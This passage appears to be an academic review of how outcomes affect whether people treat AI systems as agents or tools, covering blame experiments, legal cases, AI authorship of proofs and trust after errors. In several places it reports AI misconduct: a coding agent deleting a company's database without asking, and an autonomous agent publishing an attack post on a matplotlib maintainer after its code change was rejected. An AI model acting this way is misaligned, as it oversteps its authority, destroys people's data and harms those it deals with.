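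The choice of level can change the verdict on a coding agent. Someone who sees only its commands may watch it make a mistake and then avoid repeating it, and conclude that it has learned. An engineer who examines the language model sees the same fixed parameters responding to a longer input, so at that level no rule has changed. An ordinary thermostat interacts with the room but doesn't adapt in this sense at either level. Success isn't one of the criteria, so the verdict would be the same at both firms.

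Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on choices the observer makes. They consider four conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, its actions originate inside that boundary, it has a goal, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Applying each condition requires the observer to make a choice. If a person is holding a stick, for instance, the observer must decide whether the boundary includes the stick.

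Goals are the hardest condition to establish, since any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees could be said to have that goal. To rule this out, the observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's idea that a goal should be useful for understanding the system. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

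If they are right, no test of agency is fully independent of the observer. But the observer can choose a frame before hearing the outcome and use it for both firms. The frame's boundary might contain only the coding agent, or also the engineer who gave it access to the database. Either could be reasonable, but it would be inconsistent to use the narrow boundary for the firm that lost its data and the wide one for the firm that recovered, because the agent and the engineer did the same things at both.

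The loss does change what people want to explain, as a defender of Dennett might reply. At the firm with a backup, perhaps nobody cares why the agent deleted the data. But caring more about the question doesn't change which answer best predicts the agent's behaviour.

### Degrees and kinds of agency

Another objection is that agency comes in degrees and kinds, so a single verdict is misleading. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes an earlier causal test for dividing systems only into agents and non-agents, and instead asks to what extent a system pursues a goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, go further and describe each system by a profile of seven capacities:

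- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions available to it;
- having goals and using its resources to pursue them;
- estimating the value of possible actions;
- choosing between those actions;
- planning a series of actions and monitoring itself;
- learning when results differ from what it expected;
- doing all this more or less without outside control.

A motion-activated light switch has almost no agency on this account. A sponge larva has a little more, because it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef, though it can't plan. Chai and Railton put a robot vacuum cleaner at a similarly low level, since it can learn a map of a room and start itself when the floor is dusty. A simple thermostat would be closer to the light switch, because it has a target temperature but doesn't plan or learn. A coding agent can plan and choose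 between methods, although a person usually sets its final goal.

Learning is the only one of the seven capacities whose description mentions results, specifically how the system uses them. A coding agent that notices the login error remains and revises its plan shows more of this capacity than one that succeeds without checking. So if the agent at one firm discovered the loss and tried to recover the records, an observer could treat that response, but not the loss itself, as evidence of learning.

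Some definitions of agency include competence. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* adopts one that includes efficacy, along with autonomy, generality and the complexity of the system's goals. Under such a definition, a system that regularly fails has less agency than one that regularly succeeds. A long record of failures would then be a good reason to lower a system's agency rating, but a single loss that depended on whether someone else had kept a backup would not.

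Each of the five approaches in the table, if applied consistently, gives the same verdict on the coding agent at both firms.

| Test | Thermostat | Role of competence | What the observer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | An intentional system if the stance helps someone predict it | Behaviour must make sense in terms of a goal | What to predict and how |
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactive, but not adaptable | Little | Which features to observe |
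| Orseau and colleagues | About as much a device as an agent | Enough moves must suit a goal | Possible goals and prior probabilities |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent without its design process | Must adapt to changes it can learn about | Which variables to include |
| Chai and Railton | Very low profile | Part of several capacities | Which capacities matter for the question |

A test of agency can set a minimum standard and still allow for differences of degree. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five things of an agent: lasting aims, perception of its situation, a sense of what is significant, selection between actions within constraints, and revision after feedback. A system that has at least a partial form of each counts as an agent. How completely it has these and related features is a separate question, as is how much authority people have delegated to it.

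The objection from degrees and kinds makes it hard to say what rating a coding agent deserves, but a researcher can show that a shift in ratings is a mistake without knowing the right rating. If the agent's capacities are the same at both firms, the right rating must be the same too, whether that is 20 or 80. This applies separately to planning, self-control and every other capacity.

This applies even if AI systems have no real agency. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), people set the purposes of these systems from outside, and any randomness in their behaviour comes from decisions made during development. When a system doesn't fulfil its purpose, its makers correct it, which the paper takes as further evidence that it is a tool. Chai and Railton agree that people set most of the goals, but they think a system can have agency in how it pursues them. For example, a passenger chooses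 a driverless car's destination, and the car works out the route. If the sceptics are right, the coding agent deserves a very low agency rating at both firms, so rating it higher after a loss would still be an error.

### Goal pursuit and moral agency

These tests are mostly about pursuing goals, whereas scales of perceived agency can also cover moral capacities, such as telling right from wrong. Computer scientists have long recognized a similar distinction. *Active Inference* (2026) describes Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's weak and strong definitions of an artificial agent. AI researchers mostly adopted the weak one, which focuses on autonomy and goals. The strong one added capacities people usually associate with humans, such as belief, intention, obligation and emotion. Gervais and Nay's agent could meet the weak definition by working around obstacles, and they say their experiments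 do not establish moral agency.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour becomes the definition of agency. People may then hold a system morally responsible because it behaves like a morally responsible agent. The paper argues that researchers must also examine the mechanisms behind the behaviour.

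Kenton and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they consider what a system would do under different conditions as well as what it has done. But their approach can't settle the moral question. One coding agent might refuse to delete records because it understands what their loss would mean to customers, and another because its developers trained it never to delete anything without a backup. If both refuse whenever there is no backup, telling them whether one exists won't distinguish them.

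Chai and Railton doubt that a system needs moral feelings for norms to apply to it. They compare AI agents to corporations, which can pursue goals, follow or break rules and respond to incentives without a unified mind or moral emotions. But they treat the ability to regulate oneself by norms as more advanced than the seven basic capacities. They also think safer AI agents would need to recognize harm to others and give it weight in their decisions.

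Researchers could test for some of this before anyone is harmed. They could tell a coding agent whose records a deletion would destroy, vary how much those people need the records, and see whether the agent looks for another way to clear the login error. They could also include cases that a rule about backups wouldn't cover, such as a command that leaves every record intact but exposes customers' addresses, to distinguish concern for those people from following the rule. The result would depend on the agent's choices, so it would be the same whether or not anyone saw the addresses.

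## Effects on blame, credit and law

Even if the coding agent had the same capacities at both firms, only the firm without a backup has a loss that someone must pay for. That firm's engineer and managers, the hosting company and the agent's developer can each blame one of the others or the agent. At the firm with a backup, nobody has much reason to decide whether the agent acted or a person used it. When an AI system produces something valuable, people have similar arguments over who deserves credit.

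### Crashes in which the driver and the car both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues used stories about a car that has two drivers and kills a pedestrian. The primary driver steers, while the secondary driver watches and can take over. Either can be a human or a machine.

In some stories, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the secondary driver, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. In other stories, the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both have made a mistake. Participants then rated the human higher than the machine on blame and causal responsibility.

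| Stories in which both drivers err | Participants | Extra points for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short stories, second study | 382 | 17.5 |
| Dilemmas with one or five pedestrians | 389 | 3.6 |
| Imitation news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| Imitation news articles, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

All five differences were statistically significant, but the last is small, and it comes from the largest and most representative sample. Awad and colleagues emphasize that 33 of the 40 demographic groups in that sample leaned towards blaming the human. Even so, a 2.6-point difference would be hard to detect in real jury verdicts.

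Participants also blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a human. In the first study, its average blame rating was 68 when machines filled both roles, 57 when it was the primary driver and a human was the secondary driver, and 53 when it was the secondary driver to a human. The machine behaved identically each time, but a car with machines in both roles has made two machine mistakes instead of one, so some of the extra blame may be fair.

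In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's driving doesn't explain the result. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may be unsure whether a machine is an agent, but they did not measure this.

"Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" predicts that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when the human driver and the machine both err, and recommends federal safety rules instead of leaving the standards to the courts. It also raises the concern that drivers might not try to correct a machine that wrongly takes over, because the machine may get most of the blame when only it errs.

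### How much the user and the AI system decided

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, varied how much the AI and its user had each decided. In its second experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money. They rated the AI and its user separately, from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

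| What the user specified | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Only the goal | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Neither | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The ratings depended on who had chosen to hack the accounts, and hardly at all on whether the AI had also chosen the goal. In the third version, the user had only told the AI about his political plans and his hope of raising money for a campaign, yet participants blamed him as much as the user who had told it to make money quickly. It is hard to see what he did wrong, but some participants may have felt that a person had to answer for the losses, or may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

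The third experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Comparing the two experiments shows how much participants blamed a human and an AI for doing the same thing.

| Conduct | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the accounts | 94 | 74 |

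The human received at least 20 points more for every kind of conduct. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI as less free to refuse or act otherwise. That explanation fits best for hacking on orders, where the gap is largest. However, the two experiments used different participants, and swapping the roles also changed who the other party was.

In the fourth experiment, the AI's developer had either ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks or skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both cases. They rated the user as less of a cause than people had in the version without a developer, but rated the AI about the same.

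The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing differently. The language model received 70 and the tool 79. A lawyer might therefore protect a client by describing an AI system as several components. This comparison also relies on separate groups of participants, so randomly assigning people to the two descriptions would provide more convincing evidence.

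### A chatbot's advice and an agent's attack

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount. The airline refused to pay, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

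Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers recounts the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. He wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

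The airline may not have used the phrase "separate legal entity" itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on liability for AI, quotes a news report that attributes the phrase to the airline. In the decision, however, the phrase is Rivers's interpretation of an argument that the airline never explained. This makes the case weaker evidence that companies present their software as independent agents.

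Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if everyone had agreed that the chatbot could plan and choose. A ticket clerk can do both, and an airline is still generally responsible for what its clerks tell customers. Air Canada could avoid paying only if the chatbot was someone else's responsibility, and it would not become so just because people saw it as an agent.

The other dispute, which did not go to court, began in 2026 when an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh weighs the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog.

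The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" and claimed to have given it little guidance beyond replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed not to know why the agent had "decided" to write it. Jeremy Crane also used the word "decided" about the agent that deleted his company's data. Crane and the operator both benefit if readers attribute the choice to the agent instead of to them.

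The agent's personality file made trouble more likely by describing it as a "scientific programming God" and instructing it not to stand down when it was right. The agent was also invited to edit the file, so Shambaugh can't tell who wrote which lines. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them.

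As the target of the attack, Shambaugh had an obvious reason to want a person to blame, yet he concluded that the agent had probably acted by itself. This counts against the idea that people see agency only where it suits them. He also didn't treat the agent's autonomy as an excuse. If the operator wrote a combative personality file and then paid little attention, the attack was a predictable result of negligence. Similarly, a dog's owner can be at fault for a bite without having told the dog to bite.

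### Who gets the credit for a proof

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The technical paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. When the blog Computational Complexity named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked its proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process (*Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026).

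Anthropic soon announced another disproof, and a reader of Computational Complexity remarked that Claude, the company's model, was now an author. Another reader thought the credit should go to whoever wrote the prompt. A third replied that, according to the paper, an AI had written the prompt too.

Crediting the machine can also hide a dispute between people. Suppose a company's AI agents prove a conjecture, and an outside mathematician says the company took the method from unpublished work. The agents may have found the proof, but that wouldn't settle where the method came from.

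In the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University lists "inadequate attribution of related ideas" among the worries raised by the unit distance result. Calling a machine an agent can therefore draw attention away from people who helped it succeed, as well as people whose negligence helped it fail.

Praise for an AI system is also praise for the company that sells it, so sellers and users have different interests in these disputes. A user gains by calling a successful system a tool and a failed one an agent. A seller gains by calling a successful system an agent, and by describing a failure as a customer's misuse of a tool. If self-interest alone determined how they talked, then

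$$\Delta_{\text{user}} > 0 > \Delta_{\text{seller}}.$$

Sellers don't always follow this pattern. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla stated that "neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed" a white trailer against a bright sky, as Awad and colleagues recount. Tesla described the software as something that can notice, even though it had failed, and presented the driver as having made the same mistake.

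### Whether an AI system can be an author

Sixteen researchers from 15 universities published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses (Leiden University, 2026). They ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take personal responsibility for the correctness of their results, and not list AI systems as authors (The Next Web).

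Some mathematicians did not sign the Declaration because they would sometimes credit an AI system that had produced a valid proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* responds that the Declaration's position is a political statement, not one deduced from the concept of an author. If so, showing that an AI system found a proof by itself would not refute it. AI companies have not adopted the rule either. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

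Most publishers follow the guidance of the Committee on Publication Ethics. Computational Complexity explains that the committee excludes AI authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. Researchers can follow this rule and still acknowledge that an AI did most of the mathematics.

### The AI effect

People can also accept that a machine has succeeded at a task but stop treating the task as a sign of intelligence, which computer scientists call the AI effect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the quip that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If people reason about agency in the same way, success would make a system seem less of an agent, and $\Delta$ would be positive even though nobody had suffered a loss.

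Changing one's mind about a task can be reasonable. In the same book, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could not hold a conversation. Anyone who had agreed with Hofstadter had good reason to conclude that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.

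A new standard looks more like an excuse if people invent it only after a machine has met the old one. Some mathematicians now say that a proof matters mainly for the understanding it gives people. William Thurston made much the same argument in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* in 1994, when no AI system was close to proving a famous conjecture. A mathematician who agreed with him then has not changed standards to deny credit to a machine.

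The AI effect usually concerns a whole kind of task and develops over years, while $\Delta$ concerns one system and one result. Chess programs also became more familiar as they improved, so familiarity, rather than success, may have changed people's minds.

### What news reports could show

These disputes show people switching between describing AI systems as agents and as tools, but they do not prove that outcomes cause the switch. The systems, speakers and stakes differ from one dispute to another, and disputes attract attention because they are unusual.

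A researcher could take a random sample of news reports about AI successes and failures, and count how often the system, its user or its maker is the subject of verbs such as "decided" and "chose". Coders could read each sentence with the outcome removed, so that it would not influence them. But successes and failures, such as a successful proof and a deleted database, involve different behaviour, so even a large difference in the counts would not measure $\Delta$.

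Reports from before and after an event's outcome changed, as when PocketOS recovered its data, would be more useful. With enough such cases, a researcher could test whether the same reporters used less agent language after the good news, but would still need to account for anything else the reporters had learned in the meantime.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

Legislators can decide in advance whether an AI's autonomy counts as a defense. California's Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm (California Civil Code section 1714.46). The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

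Legislators decided that an AI system's autonomy should not excuse the people behind it. They did not deny that a machine can act autonomously, since the section defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, refers to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm".

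The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. Supporters of the bill wanted to rule the defence out before companies spent years testing it in court. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text allows evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people or companies.

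If a customer in California sues a firm because its coding agent deleted records, the firm can't defend itself by claiming that the agent acted on its own initiative. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion or that the hosting company should have kept a backup, and the customer still has to prove every part of the claim. A car manufacturer can likewise blame a human driver who failed to intervene, so California's rule does not remove the bias that Awad and colleagues expect from juries.

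### A machine as author and its owner as claimant

In 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

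Judge Patricia Millett reasoned from the wording of the Copyright Act. Its provisions treat authors as able to own property, have heirs, sign documents and intend to produce joint works, and they treat machines as tools. She wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything", but she based her decision on the Act as a whole requiring a human author, not on whether the author has a mind. Better evidence that an AI system can plan would therefore not have changed the decision. She left it to Congress to decide what to do about more capable machines.

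Thaler had a financial reason to call the machine an author. A machine can't own anything, so he would have owned the copyright. Air Canada would have avoided paying a refund if its chatbot had been held responsible, because a chatbot has no money to pay one. Calling a machine an agent can therefore benefit its owner financially, whether the machine produces something valuable or causes a loss.

Thaler also changed his description of how the picture was made. He told the Copyright Office that an AI had generated it autonomously. In court, he argued that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", which would make the machine more like a tool. The judges refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it earlier. Only his chances of winning had changed in the meantime, but lawyers often offer a second argument in case the first fails, so the new description is weak evidence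 of what Thaler believed.

### Denying an AI system both blame and credit

These rules prevent people from passing liability to a machine and don't recognize a machine as an author. Both restrictions make sense because liability and copyright law work by influencing people and companies. Millett pointed out that machines do not respond to economic incentives, so the prospect of a copyright can't encourage them to create. For the same reason, the prospect of paying damages can't make them more careful.

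A person who is liable for a machine's failures may not receive the rewards for its successes. Millett stressed that people who use AI can be authors, but noted that the Copyright Office had refused to register AI-generated images in a comic book. Someone who types a short prompt might get no copyright in the resulting picture, yet be liable if it defames a neighbour. These outcomes can be consistent if, as Earp and colleagues proposed, credit requires effort and skill while blame requires only carelessness.

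Denying an AI system's agency is merely convenient when someone applies a reason to one outcome but not the other. A company that credits its agents with a proof because they worked without human direction can't fairly call them simple tools when they delete a database without human direction. It can consistently say that the agents acted autonomously in both cases and that the company is responsible for both.

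Gervais and Nay predict that courts will "oscillate" between treating AI as a tool and as an independent actor, often without explaining why. They favour instead letting courts treat some of an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind the system. This would not make the system a legal person or require anyone to decide whether it has a mind.

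In American law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act recognize contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviews them at the time. Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to use an electronic agent for such transactions provides the intent that a contract requires. If a firm's software agrees to buy a licence, the firm gets the benefit of a low price and generally has to pay a high one.

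## Effects on trust

A firm that has to pay for whatever its software agrees to or deletes must decide how much to rely on it. Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. If a coding agent gets 80% of jobs right, an engineer who expects 95% trusts it too much and will probably check its work too rarely. An engineer who expects 50% trusts it too little and may spend days on work the agent would have done well.

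### How far one error should lower trust

Suppose the engineer knows nothing about a new agent and treats every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $s$ successes in $n$ similar jobs, the probability that the next job goes well is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

An agent that has succeeded in 18 of 20 jobs has an expected reliability of 19/22, or about 86%. If it fails on the next job, the figure falls to 19/23, or about 83%. The error should therefore lower the estimate of the agent's reliability by a little under four percentage points.

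The formula assumes that the jobs are alike and that the agent's success rate stays the same. An engineer who thinks the agent meant to do damage may drop that assumption. The earlier successes could now look like a way of winning trust, so the engineer ignores them and counts only the failure. An engineer who sees the agent as a tool with a one-off fault may leave out the failure instead.

| How the engineer reads the error | What the engineer counts | Expected reliability |
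|---|---|---|
| One failure among similar jobs | 18 successes in 21 | 83% |
| A sign of intent | 0 successes in 1 | 33% |
| A one-off fault | 18 successes in 20 | 86% |

The first reading could be right if the agent had been hiding its aims, and the second if its developer had since fixed the fault. Without evidence of this kind, the first correction is far too large and the second slightly too small. But small errors add up over repeated failures. If the agent had instead failed five of the next 20 jobs, its expected reliability would be 81%. An engineer who excused all five failures would put it at 92%, so their trust would rise as the agent's record got worse.

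The outcome can also affect what people count as a failure. At the firm with a backup, the engineer might record the deletion as a success because nothing was lost, which would raise the estimate to 87%, while the same command would lower it to 83% at the other firm. The firms may have good reason to use the agent differently, since a deletion does much more harm at the firm without a backup, but they have no reason to disagree about how often the agent deletes things it shouldn't.

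A single trust score can also hide what went wrong. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) applies a well-known model that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and notes that an AI agent can produce good work while ignoring the limits of its authority. If an agent deletes data without asking, an engineer might reasonably keep trusting the code it writes but revoke its access to the database.

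### People who saw an algorithm err

The best-known evidence that people overcorrect is older than today's language models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to predict how well business students had done, using details from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Participants saw practice results for the model, themselves, both or neither, then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay.

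People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This also happened when participants predicted how many airline passengers left each American state, and when they chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. Yet human predictions were off by 15% to 29% more than the model's in the student task, and by 90% to 97% more in the airline task. Of the participants who saw both the model's results and the human results, 83% had seen the model do better.

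Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its results in all four experiments that tested this, but seeing a human's results significantly reduced their confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Their largest experiment, with 1,036 people, gives a more mixed picture of calibration. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to predict about 30 of the 50 states' ranks exactly. Those who had seen only the model's results expected 15, which was closer to the true figure of six. Expectations of human predictions also fell, from about 17 to eight, among people who had seen only their own results.

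Participants who had seen both sets of results thought the model would miss by 6.5 ranks on average, when it actually missed by about 4.3. Those who had seen no results came closer, with an estimate of 5.1. Even among participants who expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would, seeing its results reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%. So participants had some reason to lose confidence in the model, but not enough to justify betting on a less accurate forecaster.

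Dietvorst and colleagues did not measure perceived agency. The closest they came was asking participants whether the human or the model was better at learning from mistakes, and participants favoured the human. An error matters less if the forecaster will learn from it, so people may have been less forgiving of the model because they saw less agency in it. The researchers did not test whether beliefs about learning explained participants' choices.

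Later research found that people sometimes prefer algorithms. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) notes that this happens when people consider the algorithm competent or the task objective.

### Language models that give wrong answers

People can also adjust their trust too little when a language model makes mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers told the assistant which one to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

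The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. Some had learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others had received no feedback.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
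| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The assistant's record made a significant difference only with feedback. Even then, 61% of the unsure participants accepted the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. Starting from a uniform prior, four straight failures give an expected reliability of one in six, so with only two possible answers, a participant who knew nothing else should have chosen the one the assistant argued against. Perhaps its arguments were good enough to outweigh its record.

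These participants also had trouble telling errors from deliberate deception. Those who had received feedback and heard four wrong answers rated how likely it was that the assistant had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. The average ratings were almost the same, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, even though the second explanation was the true one.

In another experiment, some of the advisers were human, and all participants received feedback. The language model persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation if it had been right all four times before, and 55% if it had been right twice. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. Errors therefore reduced the language model's persuasiveness more, as Dietvorst and colleagues would expect, but a language model that had been right half the time was still at least as persuasive as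 a person with the same record.

This difference may simply be because the language model argued better, as its messages were about four times as long. People's beliefs about their adviser probably do not explain it. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants whether the adviser was human, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. The experiments used GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are well behind the best current models, and more capable models could be even harder to catch out.

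*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how experiences with hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, had affected their trust. About 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. No change can be the right response for an experienced user, because someone who has seen 900 correct answers in 1,000 should lower their estimate of the model's accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point after one more error. Some of those who lost trust had not known that hallucinations happened, so a large drop in trust may have been reasonable for them.

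### The same record from an AI, a human and dice

An adviser's record and its arguments are hard to separate in conversation. Herold and colleagues removed the arguments and showed people only the record.

Researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 810, after leaving out the fastest and slowest. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight results, each a success or a failure. Some learned that the sequences came from an AI model predicting share prices, some from human forecasters, and some from dice, where a roll above an unknown threshold counted as a success. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next result being a success.

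Herold and colleagues measured how strongly each participant responded to past success. They took the share of mostly successful sequences after which the participant counted on another success, and subtracted the same share for mostly unsuccessful sequences. The average difference was 0.608 for human forecasters, 0.560 for the AI and 0.296 for dice. The dice clearly differed from the other two. The gap between the human and the AI was not significant in a simple comparison (p > 0.186), but it was in a regression that used every decision.

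When a streak of successes came late in a sequence, people who thought they were watching dice became less likely to expect another success. Those watching a human or an AI hardly changed their expectations, and the two groups did not differ.

Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", with some intentionality but not full agency. They inferred this from the predictions, because participants never rated the AI's agency. People might instead believe that forecasters differ in skill, so one with a good record is worth following, and that dice have no skill.

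That belief would have misled them because the threshold stayed the same within each sequence, which made past rolls informative. If all six thresholds were equally likely, six successes in eight rolls would give about a 70% chance of another, and two successes about a 30% chance. A participant who estimated the chances this way would have scored 1 for the dice. The weak response to dice may therefore be the larger calibration error, even though it looks like sensible caution about chance.

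### A fault or a choice

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the two readings in the worked example. Forty-four students followed a human or robot partner through two simulated military missions. In each, the partner led them towards an explosive that went off a few metres ahead. After one explosion, the partner blamed a sensor that was too weak, and after the other it said it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger.

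Participants rated their partner from 1 to 5 after the explosion and again after the explanation.

| Rating | Weak sensor | Chose the quick route |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1 → 3.8 | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0 → 3.8 | 3.1 → 3.2 |

Explaining the failure as a fault restored people's belief that the partner meant well, while explaining it as a choice damaged that belief further. This is reasonable, since a weak sensor is not evidence of bad motives. The rise in ability ratings is less clearly justified, because a sensor too weak to find one explosive will probably miss others. Some of that rise may only reflect the uneventful minutes after the explosion, since there was no group without an explanation to compare against.

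Kox and colleagues found no difference between human and robot partners, although with 22 people in each group they could have missed a moderate one. The explanations also had no significant effect on how intelligent the partner seemed, so people can evidently change their view of a machine's priorities without changing their view of its intelligence.

People may also see an AI system as making a choice when nobody has described it that way. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025) had 48 people bet chocolate coins on which of three cards was the ace. A robot built like a desk lamp acted as the dealer, and a similar robot recommended a card by pressing a button. The second robot's first nine tips were correct. The tenth, in a double-or-nothing round, was correct for half the participants and wrong for the other half, who lost all their winnings.

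In interviews, 18 of the 24 losers talked about the robots' intentions, and 16 of them thought the adviser had deliberately deceived them. One said, "It was their plan all along." None of the winners mentioned intentions. The losers rated the adviser as less competent and less warm, though the evidence for the difference in warmth was borderline.

They also held more negative attitudes towards robots in general. The reported statistics imply a difference of about one standard deviation on two of the three scales, which is large for a single bad tip. Manoli and colleagues found that attitudes spread similarly from one AI to others. By the formula in the worked example, adding one wrong tip to nine correct ones should have lowered the adviser's expected reliability from 91% to 83% and affected expectations of other robots much less.

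However, besides getting the wrong tip, the losers saw the two robots turn to each other after the last round and perform the same cheerful movement. A person who saw two people do that would also suspect a plot. Heimann Saadon and colleagues changed the tip, the celebration and the loss together, so they can't show which one made people see intent. A version with the wrong tip but no celebration would help separate their effects.

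### Whether perceived agency links outcomes to trust

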